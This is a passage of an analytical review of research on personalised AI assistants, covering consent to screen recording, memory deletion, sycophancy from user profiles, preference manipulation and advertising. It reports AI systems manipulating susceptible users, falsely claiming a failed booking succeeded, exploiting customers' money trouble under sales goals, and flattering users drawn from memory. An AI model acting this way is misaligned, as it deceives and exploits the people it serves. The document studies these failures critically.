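One participant in the screen recording trial told the author, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." A company selling a similar product couldn't count on such trust, so the trial is probably weak evidence of how many strangers would agree to be recorded.

The five participants reacted differently to the software once it was running. Two got used to it and sometimes forgot that it was processing what they did. One of them had wondered at first whether to be careful about what they said, but stopped worrying after a day. Another was aware of the software throughout and found its understanding of their work "kind of scary", while a fifth had no reservations. Two people wanted to keep using it after the study and thought of more data to give it.

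Someone may forget about a screen recorder because it causes them no trouble, and then they can't decide to pause it before opening a medical letter. Their agreement on the first day has to cover everything that later appears on the screen, including things they might have chosen to hide.

People also can't judge in advance what a system will infer. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, participants were on average more curious than upset about what the model had inferred, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One participant, after reading a statement about how they had persevered through caregiving and difficult coursework, was surprised at how much they had shared with OpenAI. On average, participants rated their comfort with intrusive and surprising inferences at 1.74 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for inferences that were intrusive but expected.

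Whatever the law requires, consent given once at installation is therefore weak evidence that a person still accepts the recording a month later. The assistant could ask again when it gains a new source of data or first encounters a sensitive subject. It could also show a short weekly list of what it has inferred. Some participants in the trial forgot the software was running until they went back to the list of propositions, so a weekly list might work as a reminder. But people might start to dismiss it unread, as they might with frequent requests for approval.

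### What the remedies cost

One remedy is redaction, in which a small model on the user's machine removes names, addresses and other identifying details before any text goes to a larger model elsewhere. This can stop a company from receiving an account number it has no use for. Redaction is much less effective at preventing a model from inferring personal details from the remaining text. Staab and colleagues found that models could still infer many attributes, including age and location, after commercial tools had anonymised the text. In Zaman and Garimella's study, a model with 70 billion weights filtered the text and could still infer people's gender from what remained. A model small enough to run on a laptop would probably leave in more revealing details.

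Heavier redaction makes the assistant less useful. If it removes the names of the researcher's coauthors, the larger model can't match the revisions to their recipients. The software could replace each name with a consistent label, such as "Person A", and restore the name afterwards. But consistent labels also let a model connect facts from different days, and the connections that make a memory useful are often the ones that reveal a secret. In a separate test by Yang and colleagues, removing shared identifiers and other connecting clues could change whether a model's output included the sensitive connection, even though the service, place and date remained visible.

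Better evidence supports data minimisation, which means sharing only what a task needs. Yang and colleagues compared the six memory systems with a model given the user's entire history and a model given none of it. They measured helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3.

| What the model received | Cases with the full disclosure | Helpfulness | Answers refusing all or part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
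| Entire history | 22.9% | 1.83 | 3.9% |
| Up to five retrieved memories | 5.9–13.9% | 1.68–1.82 | 5.6–10.0% |
| No history | 0% | 0.94 | 53.1% |

Limiting the model to five memories reduced disclosures by 39% to 74%, with only a small loss of helpfulness. Removing the history prevented all disclosures but roughly halved helpfulness. The tasks never required the sensitive connection, so sharing less could reduce helpfulness more when a task does depend on private facts.

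Asking the model to be discreet is a less reliable way to minimise data. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to include only necessary information, it leaked fewer facts but also left out more of what the recipient needed. Letting a model reason before answering worked better in their tests with Qwen, reducing leaks with almost no loss of completeness. Ordinary software can be stricter. For the message to the colleague, it could give the model only the times when the user is free, so the model could not mention the clinic.

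Users who change their minds about sharing information can delete it, but Jarin and colleagues found that deletion doesn't always work. They deleted all the memories and chats from their test accounts, then asked direct questions about the invented people. After conversations with no request to remember anything, ChatGPT still answered correctly 26.7% of the time, Copilot 23.8%, Replika (a companion app) 13.4%, Claude 0.6% and Gemini 0%. Some answers may have been lucky guesses, though the researchers chose unusual details to make this less likely. OpenAI can take up to 30 days to remove deleted chats, which may also explain some of ChatGPT's result.

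Even when deletion works, it can't take back a message that a colleague has already read. Deleting everything returns the user to the generic answers they got on the first day. Deleting only the sensitive entries would lose less personalization, but the user has to be able to find them. With chat history turned off, asking the five assistants directly revealed on average about 21 percentage points more of the invented people's attributes than the memory pages showed.

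Editing a General User Model by hand gives people more control, but it takes time and can be unpleasant. One participant in the screen recording trial wanted to hide judgments about their abilities, even true ones, and see only the suggestions. Deleting a fact also means the assistant can't use it later when it would help. For example, the record of a paper deadline was useful when the first author asked about watching a film.

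Users in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* often wanted controls other than deletion. They wanted to correct false inferences, and some were happy for the system to keep a true one if it limited who else could use it. A profile could attach such a limit to each entry. The fertility appointment would stay, with a rule that colleagues may learn when the user is busy but not why. The assistant could still move the meeting, but it would have to check with the user before telling the colleague the reason.

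## When predicting behaviour conflicts with what the user wants

An assistant that keeps a user's data private can still use it to help them do something they regret. Training rewards LongNAP, the next-action predictor, for matching what a person does. If someone habitually puts off writing by watching videos, its best prediction is that they will watch more videos. An agent that carries out predictions, as in the SleepWalk demo, might then start a video for them.

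Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that a procrastinator may not want a model that helps them procrastinate. They compare the problem to filter bubbles on social media, where people mostly see more of what they already click on, and to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Many predictions don't conflict with what the user wants. In the example of the researcher with new reviews, LongNAP retrieves a note about putting off papers but still predicts useful work. However, an equally accurate prediction of an hour on YouTube would score just as well.

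### Behaviour, choice and endorsement

Suppose a researcher sits down after lunch to finish a paper. Going by past afternoons, they will watch videos for an hour. If the assistant asked them now, they would choose to watch one short video and then work on the paper. The evening before, they wanted to spend the whole afternoon writing and wished that videos tempted them less. The assistant could act on what it predicts the researcher will do, what they would choose now, or what they endorse on reflection.

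Behaviour is the easiest to learn from, because software can record it without asking the user anything. The assistant has to interrupt the user to learn what they would choose now. To learn what they endorse on reflection, it has to ask when they can think, and the answer may still depend on their mood.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained why the difference matters in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch a video. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wishing that the urge to watch videos were weaker. Frankfurt was most interested in cases where a person wants a particular desire to be the one they act on. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One is happy to act on it, while the other hates and resists it but gives in. Both take the drug, so a record of their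 behaviour would look the same.

An assistant that fetched the drug would give both addicts something they want, but it would help the unwilling addict act on a desire he wants to resist. On this account, a person acts autonomously only if they want to be moved by the desire they act on.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it isn't clear why it should take priority over the others. The researcher may have picked up the wish to work all afternoon from a demanding boss, and may be better off taking a break. An assistant therefore can't just favour whichever desire sounds more industrious. Zhao and colleagues' system made a similar mistake when it treated one man's cooking with friends as a problem for his research.

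### How a suggestion becomes evidence of a preference

The conflict can get worse when an assistant learns from the results of its own suggestions. It predicts an action from past behaviour, then suggests or prepares it. The user accepts, perhaps only because that is easiest. The software records this as the user's choice, and the next round of training makes the same prediction more likely.

Parts of this loop already exist. Shao and colleagues' Coco learns from clicks on its offers, and PowerNAP keeps training while the person works. LongNAP's published results don't show whether the loop occurs, because the people in the recordings never saw its predictions.

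In an invented example, the researcher has no assistant for 100 afternoons and starts with videos on 60 of them and with the paper on 40. An assistant then begins opening either a video or the paper before they sit down. On half of the afternoons they continue with whatever is open, and on the other half they choose as before. If the assistant always opens a video, they start with videos on 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 80 afternoons out of 100. If it always opens the paper, they start with videos on 0.6 × 50 = 30. The last column gives the difference in reward that the Bradley-Terry formula would infer from each record.

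| What the assistant opens | Afternoons with videos | Inferred preference for videos |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 0.41 |
| A video | 80 | 1.39 |
| The paper | 30 | −0.85 |

The researcher's preferences are the same in every row. Yet a system that learns from the second row would infer that the researcher likes videos more than three times as strongly as before, and one that learns from the third would infer that they prefer to write. The assistant that opens videos would also seem to predict better, since its forecast of videos would be right 80% of the time instead of 60%. This can happen without anyone trying to steer the user.

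The loop doesn't necessarily escalate. If the assistant only keeps opening a video, the rate stays at 80%. But as it becomes more confident, it may act more forcefully, for example by playing the video automatically. If the researcher then went along on 80 afternoons out of 100, the rate would reach 92%.

A developer could detect the error by having the assistant open nothing on some randomly chosen afternoons. The rate on those afternoons would still be about 60%. However, ten such afternoons would give an estimate with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so learning much about one person's habit would take months.

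### When the assistant changes the preference itself

In that example, the assistant misread a preference that stayed the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant that can change what a person wants. The meaning of "serving the user's preferences" is then unclear, because the person's earlier and later preferences may favour different actions.

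In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Each showing is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his changed ones, while showing nothing is worth 0. Suppose the system has three chances to show him such material.

| Preferences used to judge | Showing it three times | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
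| Bob's original ones | −300 | Show nothing |
| Those he has at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Show it |
| Those he ends up with | +300 | Show it |

Carroll and colleagues argue that current training methods already involve an unstated choice about which preferences to satisfy when people's preferences change. A recommender that maximises clicks over time uses the preferences people have at each moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to using the preferences they end up with, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

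Using the original preferences would also keep people as they are, even though it looks safer. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the best policy by those preferences would be to keep him one, and to win him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They compared eight possible objectives and found that each either encouraged some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of the most cautious allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having no assistant, which in Bob's case means the system can only do nothing.

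They also point out that the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome, such as a good tutor leading a student to love a subject they once disliked. The numbers alone can't show whether an influence is legitimate, so somebody has to judge how the change came about.

Shortening the period over which a system tries to maximise reward rules out slow forms of influence. LongNAP looks only about two minutes ahead, which leaves little time to, for example, persuade someone to believe a conspiracy theory. But some influence, such as clickbait, increases reward immediately. If users could see LongNAP's predictions while it was training, it could also raise its score by suggesting actions that people tend to go along with.

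### Sycophancy from personal context

A profile can also change how readily a model agrees with its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 American students who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflicts, adapted from an online forum whose members had decided that the storyteller was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile summarising those conversations. The changes below are in percentage points.

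| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. A later study from Meta suggests that the facts matter too. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, and counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this agreement by 7 percentage points on average,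 while another person's profile had little effect.

The effect appeared in all 14 models but ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It also shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote the messages to invite agreement, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often an ordinary user would get a sycophantic answer.

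Memory systems can add to the problem by storing a user's mistake without the correction. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (*Recalling Too Well*, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. They then asked a related question and counted how often a model that had been right without any context switched to the user's error. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole conversation. When it was given notes from each of three commercial memory systems instead, it switched 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% of the time. On science questions, the rate never exceeded 4%.

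The worst of these systems, Mem0, did almost as badly when the assistant in the original conversation had argued against the user. Its notes apparently kept the user's claim but left out the assistant's objection. Memory also helped when the user had been right. In those cases, models that had answered a moral question wrongly switched to the correct answer 72% to 87% of the time.

In *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adding a user's mistaken memory before a factual question cut the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 56.1% to 40.2%. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models in *PersistBench*, but they searched for test cases that made models fail, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use.

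Agents that write their own notes can carry a user's opinion into work for other people. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who insists that throwing things away is never right. When the user asks in a new conversation for a decluttering guide for clients, the agent tells the clients to catalogue and keep everything. In tests across 16 models and two agent programs, later answers relied on the user's earlier claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so the two sets of runs may differ in other ways, but the gap was still 28 percentage points between runs of the same task.

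Newer models failed much less often. In one of the programs, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. But the latest models from four companies still failed 40.8% of the time when the agent had saved the claim, compared with 16.8% when it had not.

Users may not correct this themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which giving people a choice of neutral, challenging and sycophantic systems did not reduce their preference for the sycophantic one.

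### Effects on views, writing and skills

An assistant that knows its user may also narrow the range of views they see. Jain and colleagues asked the students to rate explanations of political topics that models wrote with and without the students' conversations as context. With the conversations, the explanations were closer to a student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics.

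Evidence about writing and skills comes mostly from studies of ordinary chatbots. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments with very different results. In one with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essay scores but had no detectable effect on what the writers learned. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and saved no significant time. In contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found in a study of 211 people that access to an assistant raised scores on a test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

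How people used the assistant may explain part of the difference. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, participants who asked it for explanations gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 585 people solved fraction problems. Those with AI help did better at first. After losing that help, they solved 71% of the last three problems, a smaller share than the group that never had it. They also skipped more problems, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

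Another randomised experiment, in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no evidence of harm. Participants diagnosed the root cause of a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it unaided. Earlier AI use didn't lower anyone's later performance, and it helped less educated participants do modestly better. Because the questions were about the task they had just completed, the result shows that people kept some of what they had learned about it, but not that they could solve a new problem alone.

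In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles and varied how much each request to an AI cost them. People asked for help more often when it cost less. Those who asked for help did worse after it was gone, and those who worked more things out for themselves improved more. A proactive assistant removes even the effort of asking. If the same pattern holds, people would use it more than a chatbot and get less practice. This is only a plausible guess, because none of these experiments tested an assistant that offers help unasked.

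### The case for delegation

Losing a skill harms someone only if they had some reason to keep it. Few people want to get better at filling in expense claims, and someone who delegates them may spend the time on work or friends they care about more. Frankfurt's account supports this kind of delegation, since a person can endorse not doing something themselves. The researcher might want to practise writing arguments but not formatting references, and an assistant that formatted only the references would serve both wishes.

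Predicting bad behaviour can also help someone avoid it. An assistant can warn the researcher about the usual hour of videos only if it has noticed the habit. Some products are meant to influence their users, and Carroll and colleagues give educational assistants and therapy chatbots as examples. Coco's quizzes had a similar benefit for one participant.

An assistant can predict a person's actions without undermining their autonomy, provided it knows which tasks they want to hand over and which habits they want to change. It can't learn this from behaviour alone, because someone who hands over their writing reluctantly leaves the same record as someone who does so gladly.

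### Testing the proposed remedies

Shaikh and colleagues suggest adapting methods that steer social media feeds by asking people about their values. A simple version would keep LongNAP's forecasts unchanged and use the person's stated goals to decide how to respond to them. If the researcher had said they wanted to write after lunch, the assistant could respond to a forecast of videos by opening the paper. In the invented example, that would cut the afternoons with videos from 60 to 30.

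A user's stated goals can also change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but complying would defeat the purpose of her earlier instruction. Alice could settle part of this in advance by choosing how long the rule lasts and how to cancel it, for instance with a day's notice. The assistant also has to record the goal accurately. In 38.8% of the runs that Mao and colleagues examined, the agent saved a claim as something more settled than the user had expressed, such as a stable preference or a fact.

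Asking before acting protects users from actions they would refuse at that moment, but it protects them less from temptation. The researcher may well say yes to a video at two o'clock, but might have said no if asked the evening before. The assistant should also treat agreement to a suggestion as weaker evidence of a preference than an unprompted request.

Deliberate friction means making some actions slightly harder, for example by giving a hint before a full answer or by waiting a minute before opening a video site. Wu and colleagues' results partly support using it. They set the price of help themselves, so the finding that a higher price reduces use is fairly solid, but the link between working alone and learning more is only a correlation. Friction would be a nuisance in tasks the user is happy to hand over, so users should decide where it applies.

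Resetting or correcting a profile works less well than users might expect. Mao and colleagues tried several corrections with one model, MiniMax-M3, after it had a chance to save a user's claim. In one of the two agent programs tested, later answers on the same subject relied on the claim in 36.3% of runs with no correction. The rate was 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete its note, and 27.8% when the agent had to treat every note as unverified. After two requests to edit the notes, about three quarters of the saved claims remained.

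Corrections seem to work better before the system writes the note. In Bensal and colleagues' test, the rate of sycophantic answers to moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user admitted the error during the original conversation.

Erasing the notes also doesn't remove what the model has stored in its weights. LongNAP predicted fairly well even without its memory, so someone who wanted a fresh start would have to discard the trained model too. The fresh start wouldn't last if the assistant kept opening a video every afternoon, because the new model would be trained on the same pattern of videos on 80 afternoons out of 100.

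## Persuasion and commercial influence using a user's profile

An assistant that learns from the results of its own suggestions can accidentally steer someone towards videos. A company could also do this deliberately because an advertiser pays for it. A seller could use the same profile that helps an assistant judge when a person would welcome help to judge when that person is least likely to refuse.

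### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and gives the person facts and reasons to weigh. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

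Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel at 10:30 p.m., when its records show that the user has been working since 6 a.m., is on a delayed train, and usually accepts the first suggestion they see after 10 p.m.

| What the assistant does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Picks a hotel near the station because the user is exhausted, and gives the price and cancellation terms | Rational persuasion |
| Predicts at 4 p.m. that the user will need a room, but waits until they are too tired to compare prices | Manipulation, even if everything it writes is true |
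| Writes that only one room is left when there are twelve | Deception |
| Gives true reasons for choosing the hotel but doesn't mention that the hotel pays a commission | Depends on whether the commission changed the choice |

The user's tiredness matters in both of the first two cases. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the influence would still work if the assistant explained it honestly. The user can accept or reject the reason "You're tired, so I chose somewhere close", but hearing "You're tired, so I waited until now to ask" would probably make them look for another hotel.

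The commission is harder to classify. The user has lost little if the assistant would have ranked the hotel first without it. But if the hotel displaced a better one because of the commission, the assistant has hidden the fact the user most needed to judge its advice, which is manipulation by most definitions.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish between harm in the process and harm in the outcome. An assistant that waited for the user to get tired has treated them badly, even if they sleep well at a fair price. In tests with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

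### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

Early results suggested that tailoring messages to a user's profile makes them more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than generic ones, in studies with 1,788 people in total.

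In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in ten-minute debates against either GPT-4 or another person, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent was given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Compared with a human opponent without the six facts, GPT-4 with them raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81%. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% (1.81/2.81) of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could easily be chance. Having the facts didn't make human opponents measurably more persuasive.

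The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. They estimate that the facts raised GPT-4's odds by 49%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3% to +128%. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 with personal data can out-argue ordinary people, but it doesn't establish that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

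*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much several changes added.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
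|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.32 |

Hackenburg and colleagues tried adding personal data to the prompt, fine-tuning on it and giving it to the reward model. The data included each person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions nine facts about their background and politics. None of the three methods increased persuasion by more than one point. Other methods did make models more persuasive, but they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

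These two results conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues' 81% measures a model against a person, while Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 measures a model with personal data against one without. The equivalent figure from the debates is the uncertain 49%, which rests on about 150 debates per group. A change in odds also sounds larger than a change in points. If 30% of people would otherwise have moved towards their opponent, raising the odds by 49% would increase that share to 39%.

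The format may have mattered too. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully, and information about the other person could help with that. Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive models made more than 25 factual claims in a conversation when told to use information. Predicting which argument will work matters less when a model can use every good one. Participants in that study also explained their views as they talked, which soon gave personal data even to models that started with none.

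The topics differed as well. In the debates, GPT-4 with personal data had a clear advantage on topics where people held weak or moderate opinions, but not where they held strong ones. Debaters also had to defend a randomly assigned side, which may have made their ratings easier to change in some cases and harder in others.

Smaller studies don't settle the matter. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a model that personalised its arguments did worse than one with a simple prompt, but a system that combined personalisation with fabricated statistics did best. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared AI with human persuaders and found that differences in context and set-up explained about 82% of the variation between studies. However, it used only 12 estimates from seven studies, and with so few, a handful of factors can appear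 to explain much of the variation.

### Longer histories and choices with a cost

Giving an opinion on school uniforms involves no money, so it may be a poor guide to what people do with money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), people divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six charities after reading an appeal from each. Some appeals matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, while others were written for somebody very different. Matched appeals increased donations in one experiment, and mismatched appeals reduced them in the other. An inaccurate profile could therefore make an assistant less persuasive than having no profile.

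The longest personal histories came from a five-day trial with 992 people in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed their relationships every day with a model that remembered earlier sessions, one that had their answers to a long survey, or one with no personal information. They felt closer to the model as the days passed, but personalisation did not affect this. It also did not make them accept more impossible suggestions in a test at the end.

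When the suggestions were plausible, people whose model had a memory accepted about 0.5 more of them on average than people whose model had none. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance. The models also weren't selling anything, so the trial is better evidence about trust than about persuasion.

The strongest commercial result comes from a study that used no stored profile. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book they expected to receive. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored".

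| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

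Talking to a chatbot made little difference to which books people chose until the researchers told it to promote the sponsored ones. It then praised those books and often tailored its descriptions of them to the reader. But warning about the unsponsored books and describing them flatly were more strongly associated with success. Users would find these techniques hard to notice because a cautious remark about a book looks like honest advice.

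Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others did. When they learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. The stakes were low because nobody spent their own money, and people might check more carefully before booking a $200 hotel room.

The study closest to the example of the tired traveller is much smaller. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received these measurements. Participants moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. Before they knew about the sensing, they also rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive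 on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements.

However, the chatbot with the data also had extra instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the study can't separate the effect of the measurements from that of the instructions. Twenty-four people is also too few for a precise estimate.

None of these experiments combined a long personal history with purchases people made with their own money, and none tested a profile built from screen recordings. Such a profile might plausibly be more useful to a seller than six demographic facts, because it could show when someone needs a product and how they usually decide.

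### Learning which users to manipulate

An AI assistant can learn to manipulate users even if the company that makes it never asked for that. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with the users and was then trained to make highly rated replies more likely. The updated model was used in the next round.

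In one set of conversations, users told an AI therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most rated honest advice highly. A minority, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, gave the therapist higher ratings when it encouraged them.

Suppose 2 users in 100 are susceptible to manipulation and prefer encouragement to honest advice. A model that gives everyone honest advice pleases the other 98, while encouraging everyone would please only those 2. A model that recognises the susceptible users and encourages only them pleases all 100, so training on ratings favours selective manipulation. Williams and colleagues found this effect even when only 2% of users were susceptible. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would see mostly good advice.

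The models learned other ways to protect their ratings. When a booking tool failed, one learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether they wanted to make the trip. Adding safety examples to the training had limited effect, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The models often scored normally on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy.

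These users were simulated, and their descriptions made the susceptible ones easy to recognise. A written profile in a real product could do the same, for example by stating that the user trusts the assistant's advice and rarely checks it.

Later work found similar targeting in newer models, though with a different cause. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, had 15 models act as a company's customer assistant in 540 everyday decisions. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one case, a customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, the model presented the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

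To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who said money was extremely tight with otherwise identical ones who said it wasn't an issue:

targeting = rise in exploitation when money is tight − rise in exploitation when it isn't

After the nine open models received the sales goal, the share of their combined replies that used a customer's money trouble to push the product rose by 10.4 percentage points. The share that used emotional distress rose by 6.7 points. Of the 15 models tested, 12 exploited at least one of these situations. The newest Gemini model tested was among the worst, with increases of 21.6 points for money trouble and 19.4 for emotional distress. GPT-5.4 mini exploited people less when they were short of money, and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the company's option.

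This shows that many current models will use a disclosed weakness against a customer if an operator gives them a sales target, and that developers can prevent it. It doesn't show whether training on real users' ratings has produced the same behaviour in a commercial assistant. Jiang and colleagues also measured only what the models wrote, so their results don't show how customers would act.

### The intention economy and current advertising

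In *Beware the Intention Economy*, published in December 2024, Chaudhary and Penn warn of a market in data that signals what people intend to do. Websites have long sold advertisers access to people's attention. In an intention economy, companies would forecast a person's plans, sell those forecasts and try to shape the plans. Chaudhary fears that they will "sell our desires before we have even fully comprehended what they are", according to SciTechDaily. Penn says these developments aren't necessarily bad.

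In the hotel example, an advertiser today might pay to appear when the traveller searches for a room at 10:30 p.m. In an intention economy, it could buy the prediction at 4 p.m., before the traveller has thought about a hotel. A prediction that is wrong nine times out of ten would be useless for acting on the traveller's behalf, but it would still be valuable to the hotel. If the hotel makes $40 from a booking, reaching someone with a 1% chance of booking is worth up to 40 cents, and reaching someone with a 10% chance is worth up to $4.

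Advertising in assistants is already a large business. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and by late August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT ads, which were available in 89 countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

ChatGPT's ad system interprets what a user wants over several turns of a conversation and runs an auction among advertisers (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). According to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026), it uses the topic of the current conversation, not past chats or memories. When OpenAI announced its ad plans in January 2026, it promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and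 that it would not sell users' data to advertisers.

On these terms, OpenAI sells access to an intention the user has already expressed. This is closer to search advertising than to the market Chaudhary and Penn describe. The limit on memories keeps the user's profile out of the ad auction, but it is a company policy that OpenAI could change, and the data needed to target ads more closely already exists.

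In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's chats with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see on its other services. Someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use chats about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to target ads, and it left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at launch. The announcement came almost a year before Muse, which can also read a user's email and calendar. If Meta applied the same policy to everything Muse reads, it could infer many plans that the user never mentioned in a chat.

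Commissions give a company a stake in each purchase. When OpenAI launched its Instant Checkout feature in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee for each completed purchase. It said the fee didn't influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout, and those merchants paid the fee. OpenAI said this was for users' convenience, which may be true, but the rule also increases its income.

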